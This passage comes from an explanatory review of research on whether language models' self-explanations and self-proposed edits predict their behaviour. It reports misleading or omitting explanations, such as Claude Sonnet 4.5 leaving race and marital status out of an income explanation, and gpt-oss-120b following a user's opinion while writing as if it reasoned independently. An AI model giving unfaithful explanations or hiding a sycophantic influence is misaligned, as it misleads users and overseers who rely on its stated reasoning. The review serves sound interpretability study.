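| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
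| Evidence rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The predictor's prompt contained the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. Any fact from the passage that appeared in an explanation could therefore help the predictor answer the second question, even if that fact had nothing to do with how the model reached its first answer. This makes it harder to conclude from the result that users should ask for a chain of thought and skip post-hoc explanations.

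Hong and Roth's random baseline presented a randomly chosen sentence from the passage as the one Llama relied on. This still raised exact match by about 4.5 points, more than Llama's own post-hoc explanations did, even though a random sentence contains no information about what influenced the model.

Their rewriting example is consistent with this. One model correctly answered that Arthur Woolf patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The quoted sentence also mentions that he invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804. GPT-4o mini reasonably dropped that part because it had no bearing on the answer, but it would have helped a predictor given a second question about 1804.

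Facts from the passage can't explain all of the gain, though. For Llama, the top sentence beat a random one by more than 12 points. Adding the top word to the quoted sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, even though the predictor still had the whole sentence. Perhaps the extra word pulled the predictor back towards the original answer, but the results don't confirm this.

The missing passage may explain much of the disagreement with Mayne and colleagues. Their predictors saw the full edited profile, so they had no missing facts to learn from a chain of thought. The two studies' opposite findings about chains of thought also concern very different texts. Hong and Roth asked for concise reasoning and got about 31 to 36 words on average, only slightly more than in the post-hoc explanations. The Qwen 3 models in Mayne and colleagues' study wrote about twenty times as much.

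The size of the gains also depends on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor of Llama's answers, chains of thought still gave the largest gain, 17.9 points, but the gain from the quoted sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. Even when both predictors had read the chain of thought, they made exactly the same prediction only 53% of the time.

Hong and Roth also ran a test that avoids the problem with the passage. They trained a smaller model to imitate each target model, either on its answers alone or on its answers and explanations. At test time the imitator saw the passage but no explanation. Training on chains of thought increased its agreement with Llama by 15.3 points and with Mistral by 3.3. Training on any of the template attributions changed agreement by at most one point. Chains of thought therefore contain something useful beyond missing facts, although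 practice in writing out reasoning might have made the imitator better at reading comprehension.

All these results come from short factual answers about a passage. They apply best to someone asking follow-up questions about a document they haven't read. A user with the document open would probably gain less from the explanations.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

Suppose a predictor is given Qwen's reasoning instead of Llama's when predicting Llama's answers. If its predictions improve just as much, the improvement comes from information about the task, such as the contents of the passage or the usual signs of heart disease. Any extra improvement from Llama's own reasoning is evidence that the reasoning contains information specific to Llama.

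Hong and Roth's results allow this comparison for each of their three models:

| Model whose answers the predictor guesses | Gain from its own reasoning | Gains from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

The results are best read along the rows, because Hong and Roth mainly compare how well one model's reasoning helps predict that model and others, which mixes up the quality of the reasoning with how predictable each model is. For example, Mistral's reasoning is more useful for predicting both other models than for predicting Mistral, because Mistral is harder to predict whatever the predictor reads.

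In every row, the model's own reasoning helps more than another model's, by at least 0.4 points and at most 5. Another model's reasoning provides between 79% and 98% of the gain. This isn't surprising when the passage is missing, since any model's reasoning can supply the missing facts.

Mayne and colleagues found something similar in a setting where the predictor wasn't missing any facts. They replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from another family gave for the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the replacement, in case explanations are easier to use within a family. For the top three models in each family, normalized gain was 30.2% to 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements.

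Across the five families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The advantage is too consistent to be chance, but it is small. With baseline accuracy a little above 70%, it amounts to about one extra correct prediction per hundred edits.

In some cases, whether predictors are right depends on which model's explanation they read. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that a woman in an entry-level sales job was likely to leave her company soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude pointed to her low salary and junior position, given her age and education. The researchers then edited the profile to give her a postgraduate education and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer to "no" and Claude stayed with "yes", as their explanations would lead a reader to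 expect. All five predictors were right about both models when they read each model's own explanation, and wrong about both when the researchers swapped the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. Part of it could simply come from reasoning models looking back at their chain of thought when they write the explanation. The Gemma models don't produce a chain of thought and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, which the researchers take as evidence of introspection. Including the smallest Gemma model reduced that advantage to 0.8 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero.

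Another possibility is that models have stable habits. If GPT-5.2 generally puts a lot of weight on time at the company, it will tend both to mention it in explanations and to act on it. Its explanation would then help predict its behaviour even if the model had not introspected on that decision. The borrowed explanations don't rule this out, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had not studied GPT-5.2's behaviour. A stricter test would have an outside model write the explanations after seeing a few hundred of GPT-5.2's answers. Until someone runs this test, the evidence doesn't establish that self-explanations contain information an observer couldn't get from a model's inputs and outputs.

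For someone who only wants to predict the effect of an edit, it hardly matters which chatbot the explanation comes from, since another chatbot that gives the same answer can supply reasons that are almost as useful. This doesn't make the original chatbot's explanation false. Models are trained on similar data and may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, in which case one explanation could be accurate about both.

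### Explanations that mislead

The full transcripts give more detail about the car dilemma from the start of this reference, one of Mayne and colleagues' main examples of a misleading explanation. Two male doctors, a male executive and another man were inside the car, and would die if it continued into a concrete barrier. If it swerved, it would kill four women with the same roles who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It wrote that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, and that a car shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians when there is an alternative, even if they are crossing illegally. The paper's main text attributes the phrase about not taking "active measures" to GPT-5.2, but it comes from Claude Opus 4.5's transcript.

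When GPT-5.2 chose to swerve in the version with the sexes swapped, it contradicted both of its stated reasons. But the models answered each version only once, and with equal numbers of deaths the choice may be nearly random, so one reversal doesn't prove that sex decided it. Whether or not it did, GPT-5.2 stated as a principle something it didn't follow after a small edit.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Across the ten models for which they give figures, this happened on 5.8% to 15.1% of the edits. Qwen3-0.6B had the highest rate, while GPT-5.2 was at 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 was at 6.4%.

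The paper describes the explanation as causing the predictors to be wrong, but the calculation behind these figures only checks that they were wrong after seeing it, not that they were right before. In the car dilemma, a predictor that knew only that GPT-5.2 had chosen the barrier might well have guessed that it would do so again with the sexes swapped, and so been wrong even without the explanation.

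In an invented example, all five predictors are wrong about 77 of 1,000 edits after reading the explanations, and all five were already wrong about 60 of those 77 before reading them. The explanations could then have turned all five from right to wrong in at most 17 cases. It is more useful to compare the 77 with how often all five are wrong without explanations. That number could be higher, since explanations reduce errors overall, or lower, since five predictors reading the same text are more likely to make the same mistake. The 5% to 15% range is best read as the share of edits on which explanations failed to prevent a unanimous error.

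Hong and Roth count separately the predictions that explanations corrected and the ones they made wrong. Out of 1,204 pairs, chains of thought changed 267 to 332 predictions from wrong to right, depending on the target model, and 43 to 56 from right to wrong. Post-hoc explanations changed about as many from right to wrong (51 to 65), but only 90 to 112 from wrong to right.

Even these losses may not be due to misleading content. When the explanation was just a single word from the passage, which was no help on average, 57 to 66 of the predictor's right predictions still became wrong, and 53 to 64 wrong ones became right. Adding almost any text to the prompt seems to change about that many predictions in each direction, so the 4% to 5% that chains of thought made worse is not clearly above what any added text would cause.

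Some of the losses came from predictors reasoning correctly about a question that the model got wrong. In one case, the second question was a trick question about who had supposedly killed Tugh Temür, a fourteenth-century Mongol ruler. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed El Temür, which was the model's answer. The model's chain of thought for the first question described El Temür supposedly poisoning a different man, Kusala, after a banquet with Tugh Temür. With this explanation, the predictor reasonably concluded that the passage didn't answer the second question, and wrongly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The explanation was informative about the passage but didn't show how carelessly the model would read it.

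Explanations can also mislead by omission, which is more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted from 1994 census data that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the profile was edited to describe a Black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted that she didn't earn more than $50,000. Its long explanation discussed the gender pay gap but never mentioned race or marital status. Because the edit changed both, and the model answered each version only once, the example doesn't show which change mattered.

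Mayne and colleagues looked for evidence that models mostly hide the influence of sensitive characteristics, as this example might suggest, and didn't find it. In the income data, unanimous errors were no more common when an edit changed race, sex or age than when it didn't, but they were more common when it changed education or occupation. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the edit changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they use complicated, relevant features than disclosing that they use sensitive ones. These results are averages, so they can't rule out concealment in individual cases.

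### When the answer is free text

Everything so far concerns answers that a predictor can get exactly right, such as "yes", "no" or a name copied from a passage. But people often ask chatbots for longer answers, such as a summary or a page of medical advice. Nobody can predict the exact wording of these, even with a perfect explanation, so researchers have to decide what counts as a correct prediction.

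In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted pieces of content in a model's output rather than its full text. Suppose a model explains its summary of a news article by saying that the summary includes the key event. A reader who sees a new article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics can't predict the model's whole summary, but can expect it to mention the ceremony.

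They had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation *e* into small units of information. For news, a typical unit is "the key event" or "quotes". If the new article contains everything the explanation refers to, people check how many of the units also appear in the new summary:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{units of } e \text{ that appear in the new output}}{\text{all units of } e}$$

An explanation with four units, three of which appear in the new summary, would score 0.75.

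The method differs slightly for medical suggestions, where the researchers separated the patient's details from the suggestions. If an explanation refers to a runny nose, frequent sneezing and symptoms lasting over three months, it applies to a new patient only if that patient has all three. Precision is then the share of the original suggestions that reappear in the new reply.

GPT-4 Turbo was the target model in the part of the study where people did the checking.

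| Task | Explanation | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical suggestions | Post-hoc | 0.59 | 0.26 |

So a reader could expect a new summary to include most of the promised content, but new medical advice to repeat only about half of the suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that this kind of test suits skill-based tasks, such as summarizing, better than knowledge-based ones. A summarizer can apply the same approach to any article, whereas a small difference in symptoms can require completely different advice.

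But part of the contrast comes from the researchers' instructions. They asked the model to explain its summaries in abstract terms, avoiding specific topics, and its medical advice through the details of the case. The model can follow a vague explanation, such as that it includes the key event, much more easily than a specific one, such as that it recommends an allergy test.

The medical scores also depend on less reliable steps. GPT-4 Turbo split up 96% of the news explanations correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones. Of the 76 edited news articles it wrote, 74 contained everything the explanation referred to, compared with 52 of the 90 edited medical questions.

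To check the scoring, the researchers showed the model its original explanation when it wrote the new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They take this to mean that the low medical scores reflect the model departing from its explanations, not a fault in the measurement. The check does show that the scoring can recognize an output that follows an explanation, but it doesn't show that the model should have followed it. A new patient may share the three listed symptoms and also mention a pregnancy or another illness, which would be a good reason to change the advice.

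Like the early StrategyQA results, the news scores lack a baseline. Nearly every competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could predict this without seeing an explanation. The measure also doesn't penalize unexpected content, so a very long reply could include every promised unit and score 1.00 while containing much that the reader couldn't have anticipated.

Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed a different test, in which a person uses the explanation to pick out the model's real output from a set of fakes. People could also try this without the explanation, which would provide a baseline. But the fakes are hard to choose. If the explanation is that named people and places are important, and the fakes contain just as many names as the real summary, even a perfectly accurate explanation wouldn't help people tell them apart.

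## Whether a model can say which edits would change its answer

A user could ask the chatbot directly what would have to change for it to answer differently, or whether a particular edit would change its answer, instead of inferring this from an explanation. The reply is useful only if the model has some information about its own behaviour, and there is an argument that it has no access to the facts it would need.

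### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues as follows:

1. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts one token after another, just as it did to produce the answer.
2. An explanation of how the model produced the answer would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the weights or the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes along the way).
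3. The model has no access to these facts when it writes the explanation.
4. The text therefore cannot reflect the process that produced the answer, and isn't an explanation of it.

Sarkar applies the same reasoning to a model that gives its answer and reasons in one reply. He argues that even these reasons are not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer. He calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

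The fact that a model generates its explanations one token at a time is little evidence that they are wrong, since it also does this when it correctly names the capital of France. The model also has some access to the process that produced its answer, because a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all chatbots) computes each new token using intermediate values from every earlier token in the conversation, including those that led to the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses these values to describe its reasons.

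An explanation can also be useful without being grounded, like the overtime rule in the earlier employee example. So even if every premise held, a self-explanation could still help a reader predict the effects of edits, as self-explanations often helped the model predictors in the tests.

Sarkar thinks such text can help people evaluate an output, and he points out that someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula needs an explanation of the formula more than an account of the model. But he objects to the authority people give to self-explanations. He cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real and believed it when it said they were, though they were asking for confirmation, not an explanation. He suggests that a chatbot asked for its reasons should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its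 answer.

Researchers can test whether self-explanations deserve any special authority by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence, as it should if it has privileged access to its own workings. Hase and Potts describe a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could. This suggests that a model's statements about itself can draw on something an outsider lacks, although later results have been mixed.

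### Two tests for a suggested edit

A self-generated counterfactual is an edit that the model itself says would change its answer. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. Llama 3 8B had classified a snippet of a film review as negative. When the researchers asked it for a version that would flip its assessment with as few changes as possible, it replaced "Alas, these are only hints" with "And indeed, these are more than just hints."

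Anyone who can run the model can check whether an edit it proposes is valid, meaning that the edit changes the model's answer. The check has to be done in a new conversation, because the earlier answer might otherwise influence the model. The edit should also be minimal, meaning no larger than necessary, since a small edit that works shows where the model's answer changes.

Suppose a model reads the profile of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 and predicts a high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for it to predict a low risk. The profile has four features (age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol), and researchers can measure the size of an edit with Gower's distance. For each feature, this divides the change by the range of possible values, and then it averages the results:

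$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{|a_k - b_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

In this invented case, the man's cholesterol is 240, and the closest profile that gets a different answer is the same man with a blood pressure of 115. The ranges are 100 units for blood pressure, 60 years for age and 200 units for cholesterol. Excess distance is how much further an edit goes than the closest edit that changes the answer.

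| Edit the model suggests | Distance | New answer | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 130 | 0.013 | High risk | (fails) |
| Blood pressure 115 | 0.050 | Low risk | 0 |
| Blood pressure 85 | 0.125 | Low risk | 0.075 |
| Blood pressure 85, age 25, cholesterol 140 | 0.396 | Low risk | 0.346 |

A clinician who believed the suggestion of 130 would be wrong about the model. The suggestion of 85 is correct, but it only shows that the answer changes somewhere between 85 and 135. The edit in the last row is also correct but even less informative. Most people could have guessed that the model would rate a healthy 25-year-old as low risk, and the edit doesn't show which of the three changes mattered.

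### Large edits that work and small ones that fail

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found both kinds of failure. (Mayne also led the 2026 study of 18 models.) Finding the closest edit that changes a model's answer requires knowing its answer to every possible profile, so they built three datasets small enough to cover completely. One had 1,920 combinations of age and education, from which models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The others had 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart patients, each with four features. They ran seven models on every profile, then asked each model for a counterfactual to each of its answers.

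When asked simply for an edit that would change their answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. Edits from OpenAI's o3 worked every time on all three datasets, but they overshot the smallest edit that would have worked by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease, where 1 is the full span of the dataset. When asked to edit a cheaper house so that it would be worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

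The researchers then asked the models for the smallest edit that would change their answer and explained how they measured an edit's size. The edits became much smaller, but most of them no longer changed the answer. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The valid edits from o3 were now very close to minimal, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02, but only about 40% of its edits were valid. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model found a valid edit that was as small as possible.

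| Model, asked for the smallest edit | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 |

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the tasks were much easier than most real ones, with at most four features.

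Poor arithmetic can't fully explain the failures. In a separate test, the models had to pick the closest of four houses by Gower's distance. The three reasoning models (o3 and the two DeepSeek models) were right at least 98% of the time, but they too failed to find edits that were both small and valid. Random variation doesn't explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

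A more likely cause is that the models weren't predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought and found that it calculated distances correctly but wrote about the decision boundary as though it belonged to another model. It never discussed whether its own answer would change. Giving it a six-step plan that included predicting its own response to each candidate edit barely helped. Validity on the house data rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions were often wrong.

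Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suggest this is because standard training rewards a model for predicting text and solving problems, but not for predicting its own behavior in a separate conversation.

### Why scale helped in one study and not in another

The decision-boundary study found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reported a strong one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model classified a text, edited it so that its own answer would change, and then classified the edited version.

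The share of edits that changed the answer correlated strongly with model size (0.87) and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The models tested ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, or about six doublings, so the trend adds up to more than 70 points over that range and can't continue far beyond it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The smallest model in the decision-boundary study had 27 billion parameters, so the study couldn't show how badly very small models do. Its seven models also came from several developers, while Kalyvas and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family.

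The tasks also require different knowledge. A good writer can turn a negative film review into a positive one without knowing anything about the classifier that will label it. Small models may simply write worse or follow the instructions less well. With the income data, a model has to know whether its answer changes at age 34 or 41, and skill with language isn't enough to work that out. The test of whether an edit was minimal was also looser for the reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked.

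Larger models made more of their edits in the passages that people had marked as evidence, and the correlation with size was again high (0.78). This suggests that larger models identify what makes a review negative much as people do, which helps them rewrite reviews but isn't specifically self-knowledge. A useful test would be to have a second model write edits for the first. If these changed the first model's answers just as often, the measure would reflect skill at rewriting rather than self-knowledge.

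The findings on prompting are easier to reconcile, because prompts that make edits smaller seem mostly to make them less likely to change the answer. In one version of the task, Kalyvas and colleagues had the model name the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and more like what people would change, but they changed the answer less often. Keeping the classification and the edit in one conversation gave the highest success rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. In the decision-boundary study, asking for small edits also made them fail to change the answer more often, and 20 rewordings of each request made little difference.

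Checking a model's proposed edits works better than trusting them unchecked. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found that models' answers often disagreed with their own counterfactuals, whereas the decision-boundary study found near-perfect validity for simple requests. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2025), also found invalid edits when they tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. To find valid edits, they sampled several candidates at a high temperature and ran the model on each. This was on average 16 times faster than explaining the answer with SHAP.

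They also give a formula for the number of tries needed. In the simplest case, where each candidate works with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At the 36% average validity from the income data, at least one of seven tries would succeed about 96% of the time. At 15%, roughly Llama's rate on the house data, passing 95% would take 19 tries. A model that is consistently wrong about where its answer changes would need more tries, because its proposed edits would tend to fail together. With this method, the model only proposes edits, and running the model on an edit shows whether it works.

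### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

If ordinary training gives models no reason to learn about their own behaviour, researchers can add one. Hase and Potts call their method Counterfactual Simulation Training. It rewards chains of thought that let a predictor guess the model's answer to an edited question. For planted cues, such as the Stanford professor's opinion, it works like this:

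1. Pair a question that contains the cue with the same question without it.
2. Run the target model on both, keeping its chain of thought for the version with the cue.
3. Show a scoring model that chain of thought and answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue. The chain of thought passes if the prediction is right.
4. Have an untrained copy of the target model rewrite each chain of thought that fails, stating openly whether the cue influenced the answer. Try up to ten times, until the scoring model predicts correctly.
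5. Train the target model to make the passing versions more likely and the failing ones less likely. Then repeat the process with the updated model, for up to six rounds.

The training objective for one question *x* is

$$L = -R\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R \log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

Here $r^+$ and $y^+$ are a passing chain of thought and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ are a failing pair. Training lowers *L*, which makes the passing pair more likely and the failing pair less likely. The constant λ is 0.4, so failures count for less, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight *R* is 5 when the chain of thought changed the scoring model's guess from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

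The method doesn't penalize the model for following a cue. In one example, gpt-oss-120b judged whether a woman had done wrong by eating her husband's last donut, after the user said they thought the answer was no. The model answered "no", but would have answered "yes" without the user's opinion. Before training, the model noted the opinion in its reasoning and then argued that the offence was minor, as though it had reached that view independently. (The paper's description is slightly wrong, as it says the reasoning didn't mention the opinion.) After training, the model still answered "no", but wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

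The method worked very well on planted cues. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 35 accuracy points, but the measure is G-mean, not plain accuracy. Gains ranged from 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On the sentence-pair data, the scoring model caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its score by about 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Before training, Qwen3-235B did no better than the far smaller Qwen3-4B. On cues left out of training, both started at about 35%, and training raised their scores to 70% and 61%, respectively.

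The gain was only about 2 points on general edits, where another model had written a related question, and there was no gain on a broad set of exam questions. A further experiment by Hase and Potts may explain the difference. They moved the cue into the edited question, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it hadn't yet seen. In its chains of thought, the model guessed which cue would appear and often discussed the wrong one. A user who edits a prompt puts the model in a similar position, because the model wrote its explanation before it knew what the edit would be.

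The method also failed on cues that argue against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an option. The model learned its training examples of dissuading cues perfectly but didn't apply what it had learned to new questions. Learning to admit that it chose an option because a professor favoured it apparently didn't teach the model to admit that it avoided one because a comment said it was wrong. Hase and Potts connect this failure to older evidence that language models handle negation badly.

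### Training a model to judge edits to its own prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of edits. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a model's replies and edits the prompt to identify the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short function's output in 26 of 30 runs when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 after the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b".

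The researchers turned these experiments into yes/no questions. The model is given its own reply and a proposed edit, and must predict whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. They trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000.

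The researchers then tested whether the improvement carried over to planted cues, which the training hadn't targeted. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the cue, and the correct answer was "yes" half the time. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same questions about the Qwen models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, calculated from the reported error rates.

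| Target model and cue | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50.0 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in exam question | 50.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in exam question | 59.0 | 72.0 | 79.5 |

Before training, asking the models whether an edit would change their answers was almost useless, because Qwen3-8B nearly always said yes and Qwen3.5-397B nearly always said no. After training, the larger model still tended to say no, and it recognized the influence of the user's opinion in only 11% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer.

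Training also improved predictions for new cases from the pipeline, including some based on a different source of prompts. Both models came close to Opus on these, and did slightly better than it on the cases where the cause of the behaviour was vague.

Training the models to write explanations in their own words was less successful. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy in identifying when a cue had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B's didn't improve. For one type of cue, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where that opinion had influenced the answer and 82% of cases where it hadn't.

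The researchers also gave the explanations to five predictors, as in the earlier tests of simulatability. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the trained models had learned to make confident, specific and often false claims about edits. By contrast, the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues found gains for all 18 models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since that study used tidy decisions about profiles while theirs used strange behaviour on open-ended prompts. Chatbot users are likely to encounter both kinds of task.

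### What the model knows that an outsider doesn't

A model that has learned to predict its own behavior may be using privileged access to its own workings, or it may just have learned from examples how such a model behaves. The usual test is to train a second model on the same examples to predict the first. If the first model uses privileged access, it should predict its own behavior better than the second model does.

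Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, having each model predict both itself and the other, using 23,944 examples about each. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This supports Sarkar's view that a model's statements about itself have no special authority, at least for these two small models. It also agrees with the finding that explanations borrowed from another model work nearly as well as a model's own.

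Karvonen and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found evidence of privileged access with the same pair of models when the edit removed a planted cue, while Binder and colleagues found none on that kind of task with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The effect may be fragile. It is also possible that a model must learn its general habits before it can use anything beyond them, and that it needs more training to do so when the examples are this varied. The equal scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

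### Better accounts or more predictable answers

Training can raise a predictor's accuracy either by improving the model's descriptions of its behaviour or by making that behaviour easier to guess. A model that learned to give the most obvious answer to every question would be very predictable, even if its explanations were worthless.

Hase and Potts use a second predictor, which sees the model's original answer but not its chain of thought, to check whether training made the answers themselves easier to predict. If so, this predictor should improve during training too. On planted cues, its score stayed about the same, so the large gains by the predictor that reads the chain of thought came from the reasoning. On general edits, the advantage from reading the chain of thought grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the sentence-pair data and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of ethical questions. But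 on a second set of ethical questions and on legal ones, the improvement came from the model's answers.

A model that has learned to write "I will follow your view" in its chain of thought may then follow the user's view more often, which this check can miss. The training method encourages this because it gives extra weight to examples where the chain of thought corrects the scoring model's guess, which is usually possible only when the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts report that a weight above 5 can make the model follow cues more often, and that a weight of 5 keeps the rate roughly constant in large enough models.

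A more direct test would pair one version's reasoning with the other version's answers, using questions that the trained and untrained versions originally answer the same way. A predictor would see the trained version's reasoning and predict the untrained version's answer after an edit. If it predicts better than it did from the untrained version's own reasoning, the explanations have improved. The reverse pairing would test whether the model's behaviour has become easier to predict, which is the case if the untrained version's reasoning predicts the trained version's answers better than it predicted the untrained version's.

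The yes/no training by Karvonen and colleagues already uses part of this design. The correct answers came from experiments on the model before training, so the trained model couldn't raise its score by behaving more predictably. But training may also have changed the model's behaviour, in which case the correct answers described how it used to behave. The researchers therefore trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for changing its ordinary replies. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions were no better than those of the version without the penalty. A developer could still use the penalty to teach a finished chatbot to answer questions about edits without changing its other answers.

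## What happens when a reasoning step is edited

When someone edits a reasoning step, they discard the reasoning after it, because the model wrote that text with the original step in place. The model then continues from the edited step. As with an edited question, the new text is a fresh sample, so it can differ from the old text even if the edit had no effect.

### A wrong number in a sum

Suppose a model has to work out the cost of four theatre tickets at $12 each plus a $5 booking fee. It writes that the tickets cost 4 × 12 = 48 dollars, adds 5 and answers $53. A researcher changes the 48 to 46 and lets the model continue. Any of these could happen:

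- The model adds 5 to 46 and answers $51, so the answer moves.
- The model writes "wait, 4 × 12 is 48", adds 5 and answers $53, so the answer returns after a self-correction.
- The model answers $53 without mentioning the 46, so the answer stays fixed.

The last two runs give the same answer for different reasons. In one, the model used the step enough to find the mistake. In the other, it may have worked out the total directly from the question, without any influence from the written step. Someone who compares only the final answers can't tell the two cases apart.

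A reader who relies on the written reasoning will predict $51, because the next step is to add 5 to the ticket cost. But the reasoning doesn't show whether the model will check the multiplication, which it may do on some runs and not others.

### Measuring how much a step matters

One way to measure a step's influence is to interrupt the model before and after the step, force it to answer at once, and see whether the answer changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method can miss the influence of an early step. The step may set up a calculation that the model finishes much later, and a model forced to answer before then will get the question wrong with or without the step.

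They therefore let the model finish its reasoning. To measure the importance of a sentence *S*, they:

1. Keep the text before *S* and generate 100 continuations that start with *S*.
2. Generate another 100 in which the model writes a new sentence *T* in place of *S*.
3. Drop the continuations in which *T* means much the same as *S*, as judged by a program that scores how similar two sentences are.
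4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\text{importance}(S) = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

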